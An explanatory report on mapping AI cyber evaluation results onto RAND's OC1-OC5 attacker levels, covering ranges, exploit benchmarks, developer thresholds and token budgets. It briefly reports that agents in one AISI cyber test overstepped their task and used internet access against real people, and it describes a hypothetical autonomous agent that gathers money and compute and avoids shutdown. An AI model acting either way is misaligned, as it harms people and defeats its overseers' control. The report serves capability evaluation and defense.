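# Translating AI Cyber Evaluation Results into Attacker Capability Levels

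## The five attacker levels and the kinds of cyber test

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI model carries out the work of a cyberattack, such as finding a flaw in a program or moving through a company's network. Government institutes and AI developers run them, often around the time of a model's release, and publish the results as success rates, steps completed or the length of task a model can finish. Attacker capability levels come from separate work by security analysts, who use them to say how strong an attack a given defense should withstand. The levels describe an attack by its people, skills, time, money, equipment and access. Translating evaluation results into attacker levels means working out which level of attack the results amount to. This produces a level statement, which ties a model's results to a level and gives the conditions and uncertainty of that claim.

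Cyber tests and attacker levels have no common unit. In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened mock company network in all 12 of its runs. The median run cost $168 in model usage, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, so an amateur with $1,000 could afford five. That budget puts the result at the bottom of an attacker scale, but the work was far more skilled than an amateur's and belongs well above that level. The result can't be placed by headcount, because no human helped with the work.

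### RAND's grades of attack

RAND (2024), a US research organization, published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues about the theft of model weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Potential thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services, so the report defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to give companies and policymakers a common vocabulary for them.

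| Level | People | Skill | Duration | Budget for the operation | Prior infrastructure and access | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target organization | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
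| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
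| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same range of professions, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; state resources as at OC4 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritize most |

Infrastructure means the servers, tools and accounts that an attacker has ready before the operation starts. The budget covers only the specific operation, which matters at the top of the scale because state attackers reuse their tools across many operations. RAND warns that one more attack therefore costs them much less than building the full capability. An OC4 attacker can do far more with ten million dollars than a newcomer could.

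The steps between the levels are uneven. OC1 and OC2 are both lone attackers, but the OC2 attacker is skilled, has weeks instead of days and brings some equipment. An OC3 team is ten times as large as OC2 and has a hundred times the budget. OC4 has only ten times the budget of OC3, but it also has the backing of a state. These differences suggest that AI might matter most between OC1 and OC2, where a model could supply the missing skill and persistence. It would do little for a criminal group that lacks legal cover.

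Every definition describes operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of the stated size, so the figures are ceilings, and each grade covers everything between its own ceiling and the one below. Suppose 30 professionals spend eight months and $3 million on an attack. That exceeds OC3, so the attack falls under OC4, even though its team and budget are less than a third of the OC4 figures. OC5 is wider still, with budgets from just above $10 million to $1 billion. The grades are thresholds along a continuum, and each includes the capacities of all the grades below it. A bare claim that a model "reaches OC4" could therefore mean that it has just passed the top of OC3 or that it matches a hundred people working for a year.

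The scale grades operations rather than attackers, although the titles in the table run from hobbyists to great powers. One attacker can appear at several grades, depending on how hard it tries. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of strangers is running an OC1 operation, and a capable criminal group on a low-priority job is running an OC2 operation. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. The phrase "nation-state capability", common in writing about AI and hacking, therefore does not identify a grade. RAND gives the titles only as intuitive examples, and where a title and a definition disagree, the definition takes precedence.

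OC3 differs from the other levels because it also includes insiders. A senior member of a company's research team who decides to steal its weights has far less money and hacking expertise than a ten-person syndicate, but already has access. RAND grouped the two because robust protection against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. The grouping makes sense for planning a security budget, but it is awkward for grading an AI model, because a test of technical skill is relevant to the syndicate and almost irrelevant to the employee.

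All these figures are expert judgments. The authors consulted experts to define the grades, and for the report as a whole they interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies. They acknowledge that a single scale combines qualities that can vary separately, and advise readers to pick the grade that best fits a given operation and then adjust for the differences. All five budget ceilings are powers of ten, which suggests they are rough estimates.

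### Why a defender needs the attacker's level

RAND pairs the attack grades with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to thwart operations of the grade with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts, and one at SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals. SL3 is meant to thwart syndicates and insiders, and its measures combine the defenses needed against both. A system at SL4 should thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND describes SL5 more cautiously, as a level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

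Higher security levels cost more and are less convenient to work under. SL2 is mostly industry good practice applied everywhere. SL4 requires specialized hardware and giving up convenience, and SL5 requires that weights not in production use be kept on a network isolated from the outside world. A company has to decide which attackers are worth defending a model against before it can decide how much expense and inconvenience to accept. Several AI companies have published safety policies that tie stronger protections to more capable models, and RAND notes that such policies often define their levels by the threat actors the model should be secure against.

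The lists of security measures also depend on the attacker's level. RAND asked experts how feasible each attack method was at each OC grade, and generally placed a countermeasure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers could feasibly use the method. If AI tools make an attack that previously took an OC3 operation feasible at OC2, its countermeasure belongs in SL2 instead of SL3, and a company that followed the old SL2 list has a gap in its defenses. RAND said that its estimates described feasibility at the time and that some might change substantially. Cyber evaluations are one of the few ways to notice such a change before it shows up in an actual theft.

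In July 2026 a second RAND team extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new set of security levels, because know-how can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen as well as through a stolen file. It reproduces the five OC definitions unchanged.

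That continuity is convenient because a level statement from 2024 and one from 2026 refer to the same text. But none of the five definitions mentions AI, and ten experienced professionals in 2026 can use models that were not available in 2024. OC3 could therefore mean either a stronger attack than it did in 2024 or an attack by ten people with roughly the tools of 2024. The second reading is more useful for translating test results, because improvement in the models cannot be measured against a level that rises with them.

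### From question sets to simulated networks

Cyber tests differ mainly in how much of an attack they include. Question sets include the least, because an evaluator only gives a model written questions about security and grades the answers. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), many evaluations took this form in 2023. AISI mostly skipped ahead to automated hands-on tests, partly because it often had only a short time with a new model before release and wanted to learn as much as possible. A high score on a question set is evidence that a model knows about security, but it doesn't show that the model could carry out an attack.

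Narrow tasks require the model to do something, usually to solve a capture-the-flag problem. The evaluator hides a string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. Scoring is quick and leaves little room for dispute. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks of this kind, covering skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four difficulty tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

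Those names describe the difficulty of individual tasks, not the level of an attacker. A model that solves expert-tier tasks has solved problems that call for an expert's skill, one at a time. The ten professionals of OC3 also have months to work, a million dollars and their own infrastructure, and they have to combine their skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even its own expert-level problems test specific skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

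Narrow tasks do help with translation in one way, because AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From these figures AISI calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 80%. Every OC definition also includes skilled time, so the tests and the OC scale have at least this measure in common.

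Vulnerability tasks use flaws in real software. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working exploit, and the evaluators record how far it gets through a series of milestones, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice on the target. Because the task supplies the flaw, a good score is little evidence that the model could have discovered it. Finding zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, is a separate ability that needs its own test.

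Cyber ranges are the tests that come closest to a whole attack. A range is a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses, in which the model has to get from an initial foothold to a final goal. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Having many steps lets evaluators measure partial progress. For instance, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, which is more informative than a count of failures.

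Ranges still leave out parts of a real attack. The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, so it doesn't test getting in. It has a deliberately planted route to the goal, no active defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI has since built harder ranges. The newest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into in the example above. It has stronger security controls and no planted route, which removes one of the easier objections to range results, that the model merely found a route someone had planted.

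In trials with human participants, the organizers give the same tasks to people who have an AI model and people who don't, then compare how the two groups perform. The difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much the model changes what an attacker can achieve. The format of these trials best matches the OC scale, which describes people and their resources. But the trials are slow, since each data point takes hours of someone's time, and skilled attackers are hard to recruit in numbers. AISI also times experts on its narrow tasks, but it uses those times to set the difficulty of each task, and by themselves they don't measure what the experts could do with a model's help.

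### Who runs the tests

Two government bodies publish much of the evidence. AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It consults the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defense agency, when designing its harder ranges. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The two sometimes work together, as they did on Kimi K3.

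CAISI often states its findings by comparing models. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Such comparisons help track who is ahead, but they don't by themselves show which attacker level either model matches.

Government results come out less steadily than the list of publications suggests. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of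 runs.

Developers also test their models and grade them on their own scales. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability at launch, and Constantin reports that AISI considered its own range results consistent with that rating. A developer has earlier and fuller access to a model than any outsider, but it also has a product to sell, so agreement from an outside tester is useful. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's policy, and translating it into an OC level takes the same work as translating a range score.

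Contractors support both governments and developers. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, from the security firm SpecterOps, includes AISI's thanks to the company for designing and building AISI's ranges. SpecterOps also offers dozens of ready-made scenarios to other customers. The RAND scale is also linked to the private security industry through Dan Lahav, one of its authors, who is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular.

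Government testers commonly run a developer's model with its safeguards switched off to measure the most it can do without refusals. The results therefore describe an attacker with unrestricted use of the model, such as a thief who has copied the weights, rather than an ordinary customer.

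## Deciding what a level claim says

The statement that a model "has reached OC3" might mean any of three things. A replacement claim is that the model can run an OC3 operation with no skilled person involved. An uplift claim is that an OC2 attacker, the lone professional, can now run an OC3 operation with the model's help. A cost and volume claim is that groups that could already run OC3 operations can now run them for less money or run more of them. These claims need different evidence, and published safety policies often mix them.

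All three need a fixed definition of an OC3 operation, which here means an attack by RAND's OC3 team with the tools of 2024. Without a fixed definition, a cost claim would make no sense, because RAND defines the levels partly by cost. An OC3 operation that one person can now run for $5,000 would count as OC2.

### One result, three readings

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a foothold on one machine in a simulated company network and asks it to reach a protected database. The model succeeds in six of ten attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A skilled professional would need about 40 hours to do the same work, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour.

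The ten attempts cost $500 in total, so each success costs about $83. A lone professional who already breaks into networks like this one could hand that stage to the model and save most of a week each time. This supports a cost and volume claim at OC2, but only for that stage. If the whole operation takes 200 hours, the model saves at most a fifth of the work.

The same result does not support a replacement claim at OC2. The evaluator picked the target, supplied the foothold and set up the machines. An OC2 operation can last several weeks, and nobody tested whether the model could get in by itself or sustain an operation for that long.

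It doesn't support an uplift claim from OC1 to OC2 either, because no amateur took part. An amateur might never get the foothold, or might not notice when the model has gone wrong. But an amateur who is good at deceiving people over the phone might supply what the model lacks, in which case the uplift claim would be true even though the replacement claim is false.

Replacement leads to uplift only if the weaker attacker can access and afford the model. If the model could run a whole OC2 operation alone for $6,000, an amateur with $1,000 would be no better off. At $600, uplift would follow almost automatically. A cost claim can also become an uplift claim if the price falls within the budget of the level below. An OC3 operation cut from $1 million to $200,000 would still be far beyond OC2's $10,000 budget. At $8,000 it would be affordable, but uplift would also require that one person could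 run it in several weeks with personal equipment.

Cost and volume claims matter even when nobody gains a new ability, because a defense that meets one of RAND's security levels will only *likely* thwart attacks of the matching grade. If a defense stops 98% of attacks, a single attack has a 2% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for ten independent attacks and 87% for a hundred. (Real attacks aren't independent, because defenders learn from the failures, so the figures for repeated attacks are probably too high.) *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists a version of this problem as unresolved: whether to count help spread across a population of novices in the same way as help that lets one actor do something large.

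### A replacement claim at OC3

The plainest published replacement claim is a definition from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In March 2026 it defined a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) as an AI system that can start and sustain whole cyber operations without human supervision. A HACCA must be able to run operations equivalent to at least OC3. The institute chose OC3 because that is roughly the level at which attackers move from opportunistic attacks to planned campaigns against well-defended targets, and at which governments would start to want such a system. Its example of the damage possible at this level is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline.

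Hacking is only half of the definition. The agent also has to keep itself running, which means setting up its own servers, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. In this respect the bar is higher than OC3, since a gang of human hackers doesn't need a data center in order to exist. It also means that no test of hacking alone, however hard, can show that a model qualifies. (The institute's forecast of when such agents might arrive extrapolates from time horizons instead.)

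The definition leaves unclear whether the agent's running costs have to fit within OC3's $1 million. An agent that did the work of ten hackers for $20 million in computing would match an OC3 team in skill, but only an attacker with an OC5 budget could afford to use it.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most cyber thresholds in developers' safety policies are variations on two ideas: that a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it carries out complete attacks without human intervention. The first is an uplift claim and the second is a replacement claim, and neither comes with an OC grade.

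The table below compares the companies' wording with RAND's scale. The Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and older Anthropic wording is from the Forum's January 2026 compilation, and Google's is from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The Meta and Magic wording is from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), which includes a survey of 12 developers' policies as of April 2026. The last column is a rough judgment, because none of the companies makes this comparison for cyberattacks.

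| Threshold | Wording | Kind of claim | Nearest OC grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Cost and volume, partly through replacement | No clean match: no attacker, time or budget |
| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets | Replacement | No clean match: describes targets, not resources |
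| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift, or cost and volume | No clean match: describes an outcome only |
| Anthropic, until replaced in 2026 | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Uplift or replacement | No clean match: no attacker |
| Amazon | "material uplift" that lets "a moderately skilled actor" find and exploit valuable new flaws | Uplift | Starts between OC1 and OC2; no end grade |
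| Meta | Discoveries that "would take human expert teams one month or more", made for much less cost or time | Cost and volume | No clean match: team size not given |
| Microsoft, High | "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive attacks | Uplift | Starts at OC1 or OC2; no end grade |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps "a low-skilled actor" exploit major flaws, or "a well-resourced and expert actor" beat hardened targets | Uplift | Starts at OC1, or at OC3 and above |
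| Magic | "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" with three months and $1 million in computing could probably break critical infrastructure | Uplift | Split: skill of OC1, time and budget of OC3 |

The threshold set by Magic, a small AI developer, comes closest to RAND's way of describing an attacker, but it still doesn't fit a single grade. It describes one person with a student's skills and a syndicate's budget. That budget puts the operation at OC3 under RAND's ceilings, but the ten experienced professionals RAND describes at that level would be a very different opponent. Magic's wording is still probably the most useful in the table for an evaluator, who could design a test around that student. Amazon's "moderately skilled" leaves far more to guess, although Amazon adds that it means something like an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work.

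The uplift thresholds also use different baselines. Google measures added harm against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. Amazon counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If those tools include other companies' models, Amazon's baseline rises with every strong public release. The same model could therefore meet Google's threshold but not Amazon's, even if both companies agreed about what it can do.

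An attacker label can also describe someone who might steal a model rather than the attacker whose capability is being assessed. Zhang lists "well-resourced state actors" as the cyber attacker in Google's policy, which a reader might take as a claim about OC4 or OC5. Google uses the phrase for those who might want to steal such a model. It recommends protecting the weights at only a modest step above RAND's SL2, reasoning that automated defense and social adaptation could soften the effects of a theft. The policy also cites OC3 in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, again to describe how capable a thief might be.

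OpenAI's labels need the most interpretation. Its High threshold is worded as a claim about scaling, but OpenAI has also said that High covers models that can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions. Together, the two descriptions include all three kinds of claim, so readers who see only the label "High" can't tell which kind the evidence supported.

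Critical is narrower, but a model needs to meet only one of its two conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why GPT-6 Astra became the first model with this rating, and its evidence mainly concerns the zero-day condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a newer set of 20, and Astra found and used two zero-days while working on them. In expert-led assessments, it also built working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence that a model can replace the people who find flaws and write exploits. But an OC3 team also does other work, and a model can be rated Critical without ever having run a complete operation.

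On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. By September 1, it believed that Astra met the threshold. Being unable to rule out a capability may be reason enough to add safeguards, but it is a weaker claim about the model than believing it meets the threshold. Anyone converting the rating into an OC level should distinguish the two claims.

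Some of this wording is temporary. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its safety rules, though in September OpenAI still applied the wording of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to Astra. Anthropic's row in the table is already out of date. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version (2026) took effect in July, and as of August offensive cyber was not among the policy's four threat models.

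The Frontier Model Forum notes that the policies focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model. Of the thresholds in the table, only one half of Microsoft's Critical threshold clearly covers such groups. The thresholds are therefore most useful for claims around OC1 and OC2, and help little in deciding whether a model lets an OC4 agency do something new.

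### Describing an attacker by six attributes

Most thresholds don't specify an attacker, and AISI's task tiers can't supply one because they grade tasks. A model's success on an expert-tier task is some evidence that it could replace an expert on that task, but by itself it is no evidence of what an amateur could do with the model. The score can't be converted to an OC grade until someone specifies the attacker and the rest of the operation.

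In a master's project at Tsinghua University that appeared in August 2026, Zhang proposes specifying the attacker more fully, with six separate ratings instead of the single ladder. An evaluator fills in all six before running a test, much as medical researchers register a trial's design before they see the results. Zhang aims the proposal mainly at developers of open-weight models, who can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

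One worked example is a criminal group of five people who want quick money. The table shows Zhang's ratings for the group and the OC grade each rating would suggest by itself.

| Attribute | Range of the tiers | The criminal group | OC grade suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Basic prompts to redefining what is possible | 3 of 5: builds workflows around models | None: RAND has no counterpart |
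| Prior domain knowledge | None to intuitive mastery | 2 of 5: knows concepts, can follow protocols | OC1 |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | 2 of 5: a few people, informal leadership | OC3 |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources to large, sustained facilities | 3 of 4: self-controlled and purpose-built | OC2 or OC3 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million | OC3 |
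| Time horizon | Under a day to over six months | 2 of 5: a day to a week | OC1 |

RAND's ceilings would put this group at OC3 because of its size and money, although its hacking knowledge is closer to an amateur's. A model that supplied the missing knowledge could greatly increase what the group achieves without changing its level, so a single scale would hide most of the uplift. Zhang suggests testing, over several sessions instead of one, whether a model speeds up such a group's research on its targets and lowers the expertise the group needs. The profile also helps determine how many attempts a test should allow. A hundred tries per task may be realistic for a patient, well-funded attacker but unrealistic for one with a few days and little money.

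The rating for skill with AI is the most useful addition. Someone who knows little about security but is good at building AI agents may now be more dangerous than a security expert who isn't, and the OC scale doesn't include that skill.

Observed attacks offer some support for profiles. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied a year of AI-enabled operations that Anthropic had investigated. Its findings challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or number of techniques is a good measure of the risk it poses.

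The taxonomy allows 12,500 profiles, and most pairs of them have no natural order, though a company choosing a security level needs one. A rich novice, for example, is neither above nor below a poor expert. The top financial tier starts at $10 million, so it covers all of OC5 without dividing it. The taxonomy also has no attribute for the legal cover that sets state attackers apart. Its time tiers for cyberattacks draw on how long intruders stayed in a network before detection (a median of 14 days in 2025). As Zhang acknowledges, this leaves out the time they spent preparing.

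Even the worked example is hard to rate consistently, and two evaluators could easily produce different profiles of the same gang. Zhang describes the gang's infrastructure as rented but gives it the tier for attackers who own theirs, and calls the gang's skill with AI "intermediate" but gives it the tier above Intermediate.

For now, the profile works better as a supplement to the OC grade than as a replacement. The six ratings are a good way to record the adjustments that RAND recommends when an operation doesn't fit its grade neatly. The criminal group would then be "OC3 by size and budget, OC1 by knowledge and time". That label is clumsy, but an evaluator could design a test from it.

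## Reading a published cyber evaluation

A test score depends on both the model and how the evaluators set up the test. Before converting a published score into an attacker level, a reader needs to know eight things: what the task contains, what access the model had at the start, whether anyone defended the target, which tools and elicitation the evaluators used, the token budget, the number of attempts, what counted as success, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and the software that runs it as an agent. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may process and produce in one attempt.

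The table gives these facts for AISI's main tests of the models released in spring 2026.

| Condition | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 95 separate problems, each testing a specific skill | One 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines |
| Access at the start | The vulnerable system itself | A foothold inside the network |
| Defenders | None | None, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
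| Tools and elicitation | A simple agent program | A simple agent program |
| Token budget per attempt | 2.5 million or 50 million | 100 million |
| Attempts | Usually 5 per task | Usually 10 |
| Success | Retrieving the flag | Finishing all 32 steps; AISI also reports the average step reached |
| Safeguards | Developers' cyber filters off | Developers' cyber filters off |

A foothold and an undefended network make the test easier than a real attack, while a simple agent program and a token limit make the model look weaker than it is. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

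### Pass rates on the narrow tasks

AISI defines its task tiers by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the apprentice tier at roughly one to three years of security work, the practitioner tier at three to ten and the expert tier at more than ten. The lowest tier requires only a technical background, such as a data analyst's.

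Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on the expert tier of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. Older or less specialized models scored much lower, with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

All four rates match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which is consistent with 21 tasks and five attempts at each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. A difference of three successes is far too small to rank the two models, and AISI's first report on Mythos Preview put it at 73%, above GPT-5.5's rate here. The other models trail these two by 17 to 24 successes, which is stronger evidence of a difference. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so these 105 attempts provide less information than 105 independent ones would.

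An average pass rate also doesn't show whether an attacker would benefit from retrying failed tasks. A model with a 71% average might solve every task about 71% of the time, so five tries would almost always be enough. Or it might always solve 71% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so retrying would be useless. Results that count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds help to distinguish these cases. For instance, on a set of ten long attack scenarios from Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% but solved nine of the ten at least once.

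The tiers are also a poor guide to how long a task takes, since a task that calls for ten years of experience may take only an afternoon. AISI estimates that six of its narrow tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The expert tasks that GPT-5.5 failed must therefore be mostly or entirely shorter ones.

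The set of tasks can also change between reports. To compare models across generations, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, only eight of which are in the expert tier. Each expert task is worth 12.5 percentage points of that tier's score, so results on this subset aren't directly comparable with the spring figures.

### What three successes in ten attempts establish

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven incomplete runs averaged about step 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6, which shows how much a few complete attacks can raise an average. AISI also cautions that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

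A month later, AISI reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower. The two versions share a name, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people quoting results from different versions. The exact model version is worth adding to the eight facts.

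Ten attempts are a small sample, so three successes leave a wide range of plausible true success rates. The 95% interval, calculated with the standard Clopper–Pearson method, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the model's true rate were 6.7%, three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65.2%, three or fewer would be equally rare. The table gives intervals for other range results, calculated the same way.

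| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (first reported figure) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Best closed model as of July 2026, The Last Ones | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
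| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Three successes show that the model can complete the whole attack under these conditions, though one legitimate success would be enough to show that. They also make a true success rate of 1% or 2% very unlikely. They don't show that the model is reliable, or that it is worse than a model with six successes. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Part of the evidence that the newer version is better is that it finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one didn't.

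How much the uncertainty matters depends on whether the attacker can retry. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 29% at the bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10 runs and over 99% at the top. A failed run in an evaluation only uses up tokens, but on a real network it might alert the defenders and end the operation.

The interval also accounts only for random variation across ten runs on one network, The Last Ones. The success rate on a differently built network could be much higher or lower.

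UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by July 2026, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. They also reported that the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 both came close to finishing on average in AISI's July results, so the range can no longer separate the strongest models well.

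### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was close to solving it, so the token budget affects published scores. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that about 8% of AISI's narrow tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens.

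The effect on time horizons was larger still. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The models and tasks were the same, so someone who converted the lower figure into skilled labor would underestimate that labor by a factor of six or seven.

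AISI attributes the pattern to task length. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer tend to take an agent more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The relationship is loose, since the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks within 2.5 million tokens. But long tasks matter most for attacks lasting weeks or months.

The gains from extra tokens follow a rough rule. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

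S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + k × log₂(B / B₀)

Here S is the success rate, B is the new budget, B₀ is the old one and k is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds a little over 5 percentage points. If the rule held, the same model would score about 35% at 100 million tokens. The rule can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

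Whether a score has stopped rising is therefore worth checking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the growth that remained at the largest budget they tested, C, from the success rate y at that budget and at half of it:

g = (y(C) − y(C/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. On AISI's narrow tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had plateaued, Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one, so Mythos Preview's failures probably had less to do with running out of tokens.

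The threshold for "still improving" is low. A rate of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget means a gain of only 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. The narrow-task data had 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 attempts per model, so two successes in the second half of the budget would be enough to meet it. The finding shows that the scores are lower bounds, but not how far they fall below the model's real ability.

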